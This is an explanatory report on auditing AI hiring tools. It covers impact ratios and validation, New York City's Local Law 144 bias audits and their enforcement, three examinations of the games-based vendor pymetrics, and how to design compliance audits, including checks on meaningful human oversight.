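A tool that chose applicants by lottery would have impact ratios close to 1 and would usually pass a significance test, but it would be useless for finding good employees. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that under US civil rights law, the question for any screening device is "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

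The 1978 guidelines deal with this through validation, which means gathering evidence that a selection procedure predicts job performance or tests something important to the job. Employers generally have to validate a procedure that has an adverse impact, but the agencies don't usually expect validation if the whole selection process has none. A good impact ratio can therefore mean that nobody checks whether the tool works. The EEOC text also says that evidence strong enough to justify using a tool as a pass-or-fail screen may not justify using it to rank people. For the CV-ranking tool, a vendor would need to show that applicants near the top of the list do better work than those in the middle, not just that the tool screens out unqualified applicants.

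The figures also don't show why a gap exists. Suppose 80 women apply one year and the tool selects 40. The next year, the employer advertises widely to women who are new to the field, 200 women apply and the tool selects 60. The women's selection rate has fallen from 50% to 30%, although the tool selected 20 more women. The guidelines allow for recruitment drives that make a group's applicants untypical. A biased label or a proxy could produce the same fall, so the auditor would need the input tests to tell these explanations apart.

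The tool's output is also only a small part of the hiring process. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, report from their own audits that decisions made before and after the model runs can significantly change the outcome. They have a commercial interest in this claim because they sell software that audits more of the process, but simple arithmetic supports it. Suppose the tool advances 50% of men and 45% of women, a ratio of 0.90. Recruiters then interview 40% of the men who advanced and 34% of the women, a ratio of 0.85. Each stage passes the four-fifths rule, but the process as a whole fails it, because 20% of the men and 15.3% of the women get an interview, a ratio of 0.77.

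Recruiters can also hide a tool's bias by correcting for it. They might look further down the list for women whom the tool has underrated, so that the final interview rates are equal. Under the guidelines, federal agencies would not usually examine the tool in that case. The bias would reappear if the employer later let the tool send out invitations automatically. To catch either problem, the auditor needs the tool's scores, the recruiters' decisions and a record of which applicants the recruiters looked at.

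## What New York City's mandatory bias audits have shown

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The City Council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. Employers have since published enough audits for researchers to study what compulsory audits produce.

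### What the law requires

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people in the city. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, they may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have been notified.

An independent auditor must calculate the tool's impact ratios for sex and ethnicity. The employer then posts a summary on the careers section of its website, but it doesn't have to publish the full audit.

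Employers must tell candidates ten business days in advance that they will use a tool and which qualifications and characteristics it assesses. NYU Langone Health, a hospital group, objected to this delay in a comment on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the official page for the department's rule. It had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in one year and said that waiting would prolong staff shortages. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer can refuse unless another law, such as one on disability, requires it to agree.

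Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 can comply fully by publishing that figure. The law does not require the employer to fix the tool or stop using it, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

The rule hasn't changed since 2023. DCWP's page still shows the original version, and the department's proposed rules described in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November update from the law firm WilmerHale, concern hidden fees and chatbots.

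### Employers decide whether the law covers them

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under DCWP's rule, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

Whether the law applies therefore depends on the employer's procedure as well as the software. Suppose one employer gives the CV-ranking tool's score 34% of the weight in its decisions, and a work test and an essay 33% each. The law covers the tool because its score outweighs each of the other criteria. If a second employer gives the score 40%, the work test 40% and the essay 20%, the law doesn't cover the tool, because the score doesn't outweigh the work test, even though it counts for more than it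 did at the first employer.

An employer whose recruiters read only the top of the list would have a weaker case for exemption, because the ranking alone screens out everyone below. But the employer itself decides whether it is exempt, and the law gives applicants no formal way to challenge that decision.

*Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, draws on interviews with auditors and others involved with the law. One interviewee said the definition creates "huge loopholes" because "there's always a human that ultimately clicks something". Some employers read the rule this way, and auditors told Groves of clients who had decided the law didn't apply to them. But the rule can still apply when a person makes the final click, since that person may rely on nothing but the score. An early version of the law would have put the audit duty on the vendors that build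 the tools. After lobbying by vendors and large employers, the duty moved to employers, who often have neither the code nor the data.

### Searching for the audits

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students look for audits as a job applicant might. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed pages of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask about anything the students had missed.

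| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs in the city | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The 95% of employers for which the students found no audit may not all have broken the law. Some may not use a hiring tool, or may use one that falls outside the law's definition. Others may have published an audit on a page that the students didn't find, be unaware of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or be keeping an unfavourable audit private. Outsiders can't tell which explanation applies, so researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

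Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Two supplied audits that the students had missed. One said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City.

The sample consisted mostly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it reveals little about restaurants or warehouses. The evidence about applicants is stronger. Even trained students who knew what to look for often failed to find an audit after clicking through an average of 19 pages. The law relies partly on applicants using the audits to avoid biased tools, but few will search that hard. Those who find an audit can't use it to compare the tool with human recruiters, because employers don't have to publish the same ratios for recruiters.

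### Why an employer might keep an audit private

The audits that Wright and colleagues found contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for the same project said that many, and perhaps most, tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish the audit. One employer took down a published audit that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

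Employers have a financial reason to do this. At $1,500 a day, one continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year, although the law doesn't make clear whether violations are counted by tool, applicant or job posting. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring one. An interviewee in Groves's study who had worked for a vendor said, "Everybody is scared about putting anything out that's below point eight."

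The published ratios are therefore probably better than those of hiring tools in general. Nobody can say by how much, because the evidence about unpublished audits comes from auditors' recollections. Wright and colleagues say only that their data are consistent with employers withholding bad results.

### What the auditors had to work with

Auditors told Groves that the calculations were easy but the data was hard to get. Vendors sometimes resisted handing over records, and one auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor. Many employers had never recorded applicants' sex or ethnicity, and some argued that they therefore couldn't be biased.

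Some auditors guessed sex and ethnicity from names, which the law's rules prohibit. One company assumed a 50/50 split between men and women "across the board". If an auditor assumes that men make up half the applicants and half of those selected, the selection rates for men and women are equal and the impact ratio is 1.00, whatever the tool did.

### The contents of 116 audits

The fullest study of the published audits is *Auditing the Audits*, in which Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central list. They found 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations. Many covered several tools or jobs, so the reports contained 116 audits in total.

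Of these audits, 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues' figure of nine out of 386 is much lower partly because it counts ratios rather than audits. A full audit has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. If each ratio independently had a 9-in-386 chance of being below 0.8, about 42% of full audits would include at least one.

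Some of the groups are very small, so their low ratios may be due to chance, and the 53% figure doesn't mean that half of the tools discriminate. When Gerchick and colleagues treated the results by sex, by race and by the two combined as separate sets, 23% of the sets contained a ratio below 0.8. None of those sets compared people by sex alone. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a non-White group's rate was less than four-fifths of a White group's. The rest showed no clear pattern. A regulator could reasonably use these results to decide which tools to examine first, but would need significance tests and the employer's actual cut-offs before concluding much about any one tool.

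Many of the audits were also weak evidence about the employer that posted them. The rule allows auditors to pool records from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer's audit may contain few or none of its own applicants, and readers usually couldn't tell how many. Audits that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted for tools from HireVue, a hiring-software vendor, appeared to include results from the same analyses.

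The rule also allows invented "test data" when there aren't enough real records for a statistically significant audit. Real records were used in 75% of the reports and test data in 16%, and the researchers couldn't identify the source for the other 9%. In some cases the auditor used a random number generator to produce applicants' scores. Random scores produce ratios close to 1 whether the tool is fair or badly biased, because the audit never uses the tool's own scores.

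The law requires employers to disclose when they first used the tool, but the researchers couldn't find the date in 86% of the audits. In 54%, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest selection rate, as the rule requires. Most of these audits came from one firm, which had combined the data in a way that sometimes made a group without the highest rate the comparator.

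Some companies nevertheless made broad claims about audit results. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", though the audit's public version didn't give the number of applicants in each group. An auditor declared that tools had "passed", including tools for which it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by that firm in which a tool had failed anything.

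### Applicants whose race or sex is unknown

Race or sex was missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits, and in several, applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. The ratios leave these applicants out, and Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much including them could change the ratios.

Suppose n applicants are known to belong to a group and the tool selected s of them. Another x applicants are of unknown race or sex. At one extreme, all x belong to the group and the tool rejected every one of them. At the other, all x belong to the group and the tool selected every one. The group's true selection rate lies between these extremes:

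s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

If the tool selected 50 of 100 known members of the group, the audit would report a selection rate of 0.50. If it is unknown whether another 50 applicants belong to the group, the actual rate could be as low as 0.33 (50/150) or as high as 0.67 (100/150).

The researchers bounded the impact ratio by dividing both figures by the selection rate of the most selected group. If that rate is 0.60, the audit reports a ratio of 0.83, which is above the four-fifths threshold, but the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.56 to 1.11. A ratio above 1 would mean that the group actually had the highest selection rate.

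On this assumption, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. That figure takes the worst case for each ratio separately. The unknown applicants couldn't bring all of these ratios below 0.8 at once, because the same people can't all be Black women for one ratio and all Asian men for another.

The researchers also tried a milder assumption, that the unknown applicants have the same mix of races and sexes as the known ones. If the group in the example makes up a fifth of the known applicants, it gets ten of the 50 unknown applicants. Its selection rate then lies between 50/110 and 60/110, and its impact ratio between 0.76 and 0.91. Under this assumption, 28% of the ratios across all the audits could be below 0.8. The assumption may be too mild, because people who decline to state their race may differ from those who answer. Gerchick and colleagues thought it unlikely to hold in practice.

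An auditor can narrow the range without learning anyone's race, because the employer knows how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected. Suppose it selected 20 of the 50. The group's selection rate is lowest if all 30 rejected applicants belong to the group and none of the 20 selected ones do, which gives 50/130, or 0.38. It is highest if all 20 selected applicants belong to the group and none of the 30 rejected ones do, which gives 70/120, or 0.58. This range is more than a third narrower than the original range of 0.33 to 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report selection rates for unknown applicants partly for this purpose, but the rule doesn't require it.

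### Enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 information line with test complaints about hiring tools. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the calls went to the wrong place and never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

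This matters because DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations. It had received very few, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026) in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*. A low number of complaints is poor evidence of compliance if most complaints don't reach DCWP, and applicants seldom know that a tool scored them.

DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, including with the auditor's independence, the data and methods, and where the company had posted its audit. All 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, which researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled, so neither review could have found an employer that used a biased tool and published nothing.

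DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly, train its staff, get technical help from the city's technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential problems the Comptroller had identified. Timko and Schmidt, who describe these refusals, work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits. The firm benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement, but reporting the refusals would be unlikely to help its sales.

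Those refusals leave the main gap open. Better handling of complaints will help applicants who already suspect a violation, but they have little reason to suspect one if the employer never discloses its tool.

DCWP may become more active anyway. Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in 2026, and the mayor has increased its budget and staff. WilmerHale lists algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. The department also has a new research and analytics division, which could look for missing audits much as the Cornell students did, and the commissioner, unlike the students, can issue subpoenas.

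### The case for the law

Before 2023 the public had almost no figures on how commercial hiring tools treated different groups. Private employers, unlike the public agency that held the COMPAS scores, don't have to release such records on request. Local Law 144 produced 116 audits that outsiders could collect and criticise. Gerchick and colleagues have published their collection as an open dataset, and outsiders learned of the random test data only because the law made employers post their results.

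The law also gave auditors a standard calculation. Some auditors told Groves that the law had led companies to adopt wider safeguards they might not otherwise have considered. One interviewee compared the law to a first pancake, which is always "pretty awful" but makes the later ones better. Consumer Reports, which helped with the Cornell study, likewise calls the law a starting gun in *New Research*. These are mostly the views of people who took part, and no study shows that the law has reduced discrimination. Because of null compliance, Wright and colleagues doubt that anyone could currently find out whether it has.

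Many of the problems come from the wording of the law and its implementing rule, which the city could change. Wright and colleagues propose the first change in the table, and Gerchick and colleagues propose the others.

| Fault | Repair |
|---|---|
| Employers judge whether their use of a tool counts | Cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer uses the result |
| Audits are hard to find, and new ones replace old ones | Have employers file every audit with the city, in a standard format, for a permanent public register |
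| The median score stands in for the employer's cut-off | Report disparities across the whole range of scores, with the cut-offs that employers use |
| Readers can't tell whose applicants are in the data | Explain where the records came from and how the auditor combined them |
| Unknown applicants disappear from the ratios | Report their selection rates and give bounds for each ratio |
| An employer can use a tool without publishing an audit and go unnoticed | Require it to register an audit before using the tool |

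The first and last repairs would probably help most. Together they would let the city treat a missing audit as a violation without asking each employer how much weight it gives a score. More detailed ratios would help less if employers could still keep unfavorable ones private.

A better-drafted law would not fix every problem. Better audits would probably reveal more low impact ratios, which would give employers more reason to fear lawsuits, and a city can't protect them from claims under federal law. It also can't make applicants state their race. Gerchick and colleagues expect that adopting all ten of their recommendations would still not be enough to make such audits effective.

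Legislators elsewhere may decide that the audits aren't worth the trouble. Connecticut's SB5, whose rules on hiring tools take effect in October 2027, draws on New York's law but requires only notices, according to Cunningham and Witt. Employers will have to tell applicants the tool's trade name, its purpose and the kinds of personal data it analyses, but they won't have to calculate or publish how often it selects members of each group.

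## One hiring vendor examined three times

Many of the audits published in New York combine applicants for different jobs, and sometimes for different employers. Three examinations of pymetrics, a vendor of hiring tests, show how much bias this can hide. Outside auditors checked its software in 2020, its own researchers later published results for real applicants, and a university team then analysed four years of its records. The first two examinations found no bias that would concern a regulator. The third found that about a quarter of applications from Black applicants were for jobs where the software put Black applicants at a serious disadvantage.

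Pymetrics assesses applicants with 12 or 16 short online games instead of reading their CVs. In one game, for example, applicants pop balloons to measure their appetite for risk. For each role, at least 50 of the employer's current staff play the same games, and pymetrics trains a model to distinguish their play from other people's. The model then recommends applicants who play like the staff.

### The audit that the vendor paid for

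Four computer scientists from Northeastern University did the first examination. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* (Wilson, Mislove and colleagues) describes unusually good access. The auditors read the source code and internal manuals, and watched a data scientist build a model. Pymetrics gave them its working files for seven finished models, five of which it had picked at random from recent projects, and the underlying data for one. The company paid for the audit in full, through a grant to the university, before it saw the findings. The auditors could publish bad results after giving the company 30 days to fix the problems.

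The company claimed that it released a model only if the model passed the four-fifths rule in a test. The test used a "bias group", typically more than 10,000 past players who had stated their race and sex, with each group equally represented. The auditors set out to answer five questions:

- Did the code calculate the impact ratios correctly?
- Did the models use race or sex as an input?
- Could an employer get a biased model through by supplying bad data?
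- Could staff release a biased model by mistake or on purpose?
- Did the company's way of filling in missing game data distort the test?

The code was correct, and the models used neither race nor sex. When the auditors supplied invented staff data with too many white men, the software either failed to produce a model or produced one that passed the test. A data scientist could have skipped the test, but company policy required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a colleague. Black players had more missing data than others, but better ways of filling the gaps hardly changed the ratios.

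*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, a 2021 paper by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues that four pymetrics employees co-wrote, concludes that the company "passed the audit". This was closer to a compliance audit than a bias audit, because it measured the company against its own promise. The auditors had agreed not to question the four-fifths rule or test combinations of race and gender, such as Black women. They also didn't examine whether the company's games predict job performance, or how it checked models already in use.

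The two publications differ in what they say about alternative models. The auditors' own report describes one that had a clearly better impact ratio at a strict cut-off but recognised only 68% of the successful employees, compared with 75% for the original. The joint paper says that the auditors found no model that outperformed the original "in terms of fairness or predictive performance", and omits the results. That wording is defensible if a better model has to be at least as accurate, but readers of the joint paper wouldn't learn that a fairer, less accurate model was available.

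### The vendor's own figures

Pymetrics's researchers then studied actual job applicants. Across 60 models, 26 employers and about 400,000 candidates, they reported an average impact ratio of 0.93 for Black candidates compared with White candidates, which is above 0.8.

But an average is weak evidence about any one model. The models' ratios had a standard deviation of 0.10, so some may well have been below 0.8.

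### The records of 4.2 million applications

For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained pymetrics's records of 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. The company shared the data voluntarily and could remove confidential information from the paper, but it could not veto the findings.

The researchers first pooled all the applications. The models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio of the Black rate to the White rate was 0.90, which agrees with the company's conclusion.

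They then examined each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact on a group if the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with enough race data | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact, before correction | 136 (17.6%) | 75 (8.5%) |
| Positions with adverse impact, after correction | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) |
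| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.70% | 18.53% |

To correct for multiple testing, the researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with 0.05 × k divided by the number of tests. With 772 tests, the threshold is about 0.00006 for the smallest p-value and 0.0065 for the hundredth. The method is designed to keep false alarms to about 5% of the results it flags, or roughly four of the 82 positions.

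Those 82 positions received a large share of Black applicants' applications because they were big. They averaged about 490 applications from Black applicants, compared with fewer than 170 for the other 690 positions. A gap is also easier to detect in a larger position, so the test probably missed some smaller positions with equally bad ratios.

If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions as often as the most selected group, 11,513 more of their applications would have succeeded, or 29 in every 100. The pooled rate for Black applicants would have risen from 52.5% to about 60%, which is higher than the White rate. Severe gaps in a minority of positions are therefore enough to account for the pooled gap of six points, even without a mild disadvantage across all jobs.

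Bommasani and colleagues also tested the combinations of race and gender that the 2020 audit had left out. About 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women. Testing combinations finds more adverse impact partly because each group is compared with the highest selection rate, which tends to be higher among eight groups than among four.

### How pooling hides a gap

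Suppose two jobs each have 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 40 (40%) | 60 (60%) | 0.67 |
| Job 2 | 60 (60%) | 40 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Both jobs pooled | 100 (50%) | 100 (50%) | 1.00 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule, but the pooled figures show perfect equality. That equality doesn't help the members of group A who wanted job 1. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, that the pymetrics data roughly followed this pattern, with a group doing well in some kinds of job and badly in others.

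The published figures suggest that dilution mattered more than cancellation. Only four of 877 positions had adverse impact on White applicants, so few severe gaps in the opposite direction could cancel the others out. As an example of dilution, suppose nine jobs each select 50% of both groups, and a tenth job of the same size selects 25% of group A and 50% of group B. The pooled ratio is 0.95, although the ratio for the tenth job is 0.50.

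Averaging across similar jobs can still hide adverse impact in individual positions. In computing and mathematical jobs, the average ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the threshold, but eight of the 48 positions had adverse impact on them.

Pooling can also create a gap that doesn't exist in any single job. Suppose one job has a selection rate of 80% for both groups and another has a rate of 20% for both. If 80 of the 100 applicants from group A apply for the job with the 20% rate, and 80 of the 100 from group B apply for the other, the pooled rates are 32% for A and 68% for B. The ratio is 0.47, though the groups have equal selection rates within each job.

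Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend measuring adverse impact for each position, which is also how US guidelines define it. The drawback is small samples. More than half of the 1,746 positions had too little race data to produce a result for Black applicants, and many ordinary employers would have the same problem. A vendor could publish separate ratios wherever the numbers allow and pool only the rest.

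### What the records leave uncertain

About 60% of the applicants had no recorded race. Employers decide whether pymetrics may ask for it, so the results mostly describe employers that allowed the question. The researchers expect they underestimated total adverse impact, because they couldn't count applicants whose race was missing or test positions with too little data. That expectation is reasonable for the number of people affected, but complete data could move the percentages in either direction.

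The figures are also not a count of violations of US law. Applicants came from many countries, and the most common city was London. The researchers applied the company's standard cut-off, a score of 0.5, though some employers sorted applicants into three or five tiers instead. They had no data on who got the jobs or how well the models predicted performance. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

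The records also do not show what caused the gaps. Bana guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. For example, people who live near the poverty line may treat risk differently from people who have never missed a meal. She also suspects that the staff whose play trained the models were not very diverse.

### Why the findings don't conflict

Wilson and colleagues confirmed pymetrics's claim that its standard process tested models on a reference group before release. The company's researchers found that its models had only a small average effect on Black applicants' chances. Bommasani and colleagues found that the effect was severe for some of the jobs people applied for. All three findings can be true, because a model that passes the test on the reference group can still fail with the applicants for a particular job.

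Suppose a model selects 80% of people who play quickly and 20% of people who play slowly. In the bias group, half of the Black players and half of the White players are quick, so the model selects 50% of each. Among the applicants for a job in finance, 40% of Black applicants and 70% of White applicants are quick. The same model selects 44% of these Black applicants and 62% of the White applicants, a ratio of 0.71.

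Wilson and colleagues warned that the bias group might not resemble the applicants for a given job. They were partly reassured because pymetrics said it retested models on real applicants and replaced any that failed, but they had not audited those checks.

According to the company's testing manual, which the auditors quote, staff were supposed to calculate ratios separately for each position and location. If pymetrics did this with real applicants, it should have noticed many of the gaps that Bommasani and colleagues later found. Neither study shows whether it did. Staff were also supposed to leave out any group that made up less than 2% of the data, and a job could open and close between yearly checks, so even a careful team might have missed some gaps.

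An employer that buys such a tool should therefore ask to see the results for its own positions, as Rishi Bommasani advises in Smith's interview. Neither a pre-release test nor a vendor-wide average can replace them.

### Rejection by every employer

Bommasani and colleagues also looked at what happens to people who apply to several employers that use the same vendor. Pymetrics reuses a person's game results for 330 days, so a second application may not involve a new test. At least 42 models served more than one company. Someone who applied to two companies that shared a model could get the same score twice without knowing it.

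Even different models often rejected the same people. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation at all. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so if their decisions had been independent, the figure would have been roughly 3% (0.418⁴). The researchers made a more careful comparison using each position's own rejection rate and still found more people rejected for every position than independence would predict. Among the 522 people who applied to ten positions, only about 21 (4%) were rejected every time.

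For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the rate of complete rejection was close to what independent decisions would produce. The researchers suggest the difference may come from relying on a single vendor.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the economists designed their invented applicants to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in quality, and ten separate human recruiters might also reject a weak one. The researchers acknowledge that they could not measure applicants' quality. Their data show that rejections cluster on the same people, but not how much of that clustering is undeserved.

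A simulation gives some idea of how much applying more widely would help. Pymetrics ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. Real applicants don't apply for that many jobs, so the researchers also limited each person to models linked by shared applicants to the jobs they had really chosen. It then took 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models' decisions had been independent.

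An audit of one employer can't detect this pattern, because the employer doesn't know who else rejected its applicants. A bias audit of the vendor could also miss it, since the people every model rejects may not share a protected characteristic. The vendor has the records needed to check for it, and Bommasani and colleagues suggest that regulators use their investigative powers to obtain them.

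## Carrying out a compliance audit

Pymetrics's testing manual required staff to calculate impact ratios separately for each position, but neither the auditors nor the later researchers established whether they did. A compliance audit can answer that kind of question. The auditor takes a rule, works out what records would exist if people had followed it, and checks whether those records exist and are accurate.

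### The criterion audit

In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) describe the criterion audit, a procedure they modelled on financial auditing. An independent auditor checks a system against a published list of criteria, and the system complies only if it satisfies all of them. All six researchers worked for BABL AI, a company that has used the procedure for audits under New York's Local Law 144 since 2022. They therefore had both practical experience of the procedure and a commercial interest in it.

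Once someone has written the criteria, the audit has five steps:

1. The auditor fixes the scope. Through a questionnaire or interviews, they establish what the system does, who uses it and what the audit will leave out.
2. The organisation submits documents for each criterion. The auditor reads them, asks for more or interviews staff where necessary, and forms a preliminary opinion.
3. The auditor checks that the evidence is true, for example by reading message logs or watching staff repeat a calculation.
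4. The auditor publishes a report with a finding for each criterion, an overall outcome and a formal opinion.
5. The auditor issues a certificate that records the outcome.

The third step matters because a document may describe what an organisation intends to do rather than what it does. The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), on the British regulator's audits of recruitment software, describes a vendor that promised in its privacy notice to keep candidates' profiles for only one year. But the year restarted every time the vendor updated a profile, so it kept most of its database indefinitely, which an auditor who read only the notice would have missed.

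The auditor can test the system directly or check tests the organisation has run. Lam and colleagues prefer the second approach because it is cheaper for a company with many systems and auditors don't have to judge the quality of their own tests. They accept that direct testing protects better against rubber-stamping. That seems the more serious concern, because an organisation that runs its own tests also chooses what to test. The ICO found a vendor whose outside bias test used only artificial data. That vendor would still have met the criterion "an external firm has tested the tool for bias". A sensible compromise is for the auditor to review the records of most tests and repeat the few that matter most.

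Sometimes the auditor can't tell whether the organisation has met a criterion, perhaps because a supplier won't release its records. Financial auditors have a standard report for this, the disclaimer of opinion, which explains why they are giving no opinion. Lam and colleagues note that AI auditing has no widely accepted equivalent. Until it does, an auditor should report "could not determine" separately from "not met", and shouldn't certify the system in either case.

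### Writing the criteria

For each control, the ICO's audit toolkit for AI lists the objective, the risk and the evidence an auditor might ask for. One criterion works well because an auditor can check it by comparing two dates. It requires organisations that get personal data from someone other than the person it describes to give that person privacy information within a month. Another criterion, that there should be no sign of "overly-frequent" software updates, works poorly because two auditors could easily disagree about how many are too many. According to the toolkit, frequent updates may mean that nobody checks them before release. A better criterion would be that a second engineer approved each update before release, which an auditor could verify from the release log.

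An organization can meet a precise requirement without serving its purpose. For example, an auditor can confirm from a release log that a second engineer clicked "approve" but not that they read the code. Lam and colleagues describe the same problem in regulation, where almost anyone can pass an audit if the requirements are too broad, and the audit becomes a checklist exercise if they are too narrow.

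Their own list for New York's hiring law has 14 criteria, of which eight cover the calculation of impact ratios, three governance and three risk assessment. For example, the employer or vendor must justify what it counts as selection, and must have someone accountable for bias who can influence changes to the product. Findings under one group of criteria are meant to inform the assessment of the others. If the risk assessment finds that recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of results, the auditor checking the ratios should ask whether the calculation accounts for who appears on that page.

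This audit is more useful than the one the city requires, but a company could comply with the law and still fail the audit, because Local Law 144 does not require a governance structure, a risk assessment or a significance test. The audit report should state which criteria come from the law and which the auditor added, so that readers don't mistake failing an added criterion for breaking the law.

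### Human oversight, from the legal text to the finding

Suppose a British employer uses the CV-ranking tool and has a policy that recruiters, not the tool, decide whom to reject. Under UK data protection law, a significant decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it. According to *Algorithms in the hiring room*, an article by the law firm Browne Jacobson, to be meaningfully involved a person must be able to genuinely influence the outcome before it takes effect, and must have the authority and competence to change it.

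In one recruitment round, the tool recommends rejecting 9,000 of 12,000 applicants. The auditor divides the duty into four criteria.

| Criterion | Evidence | What the auditor finds | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recruiter confirms each rejection before the employer sends it | Written procedure, times of confirmations and emails | The recruiter confirmed first in all 59 cases sampled | Met |
| Recruiters have the authority to overrule the tool | Job descriptions, a demonstration of the software | Any recruiter can advance any applicant | Met |
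| Recruiters know how the tool works and where it fails | Training records, interviews | All three recruiters took the course and can explain the tool's limits | Met |
| Recruiters consider the application before they confirm | Logs of CVs opened, time spent, record of decisions overruled | Recruiters opened 2% of the CVs and never overruled the tool | Not met |

The auditor samples 59 rejections because, if all of them were confirmed, the auditor can say with about 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of all rejections went out without confirmation. If a share d of all rejections went out unconfirmed, the chance that a random sample of n contains none of them is (1 − d)ⁿ. For d = 5% and n = 59, this is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. With a clean sample of 59, up to 450 of the 9,000 rejections could still have gone out unconfirmed. Lowering the limit to 1% would take a clean sample of 299.

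The employer would pass an audit of its documents, because it has a written procedure, the right permissions and a training course. But according to the logs, the recruiters spent 30 hours in total on the 9,000 rejections, an average of 12 seconds each. Interviews might reveal why. If confirming a rejection takes one click and overruling the tool requires a written explanation to a manager, a busy recruiter will rarely overrule it.

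A record of no overruled decisions isn't proof on its own, since the tool might have been right every time. The auditor can test this by drawing 200 rejected applications at random and having experienced recruiters judge them without seeing the ranking. These recruiters should apply the employer's usual standard and know how many interview places there are. If they would have interviewed 20 of the 200 (10%), people who read the CVs disagree with the tool fairly often. Across all 9,000 rejections, they would disagree about roughly 900 applicants, with a 95% confidence interval of about 600 to 1,300. If they agreed with the tool in nearly every case, the lack of overruled decisions would be much less worrying, although the recruiters who used the tool still wouldn't have read the CVs.

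Recruiters could meet a requirement to overrule at least 5% of the tool's recommendations by changing decisions at random.

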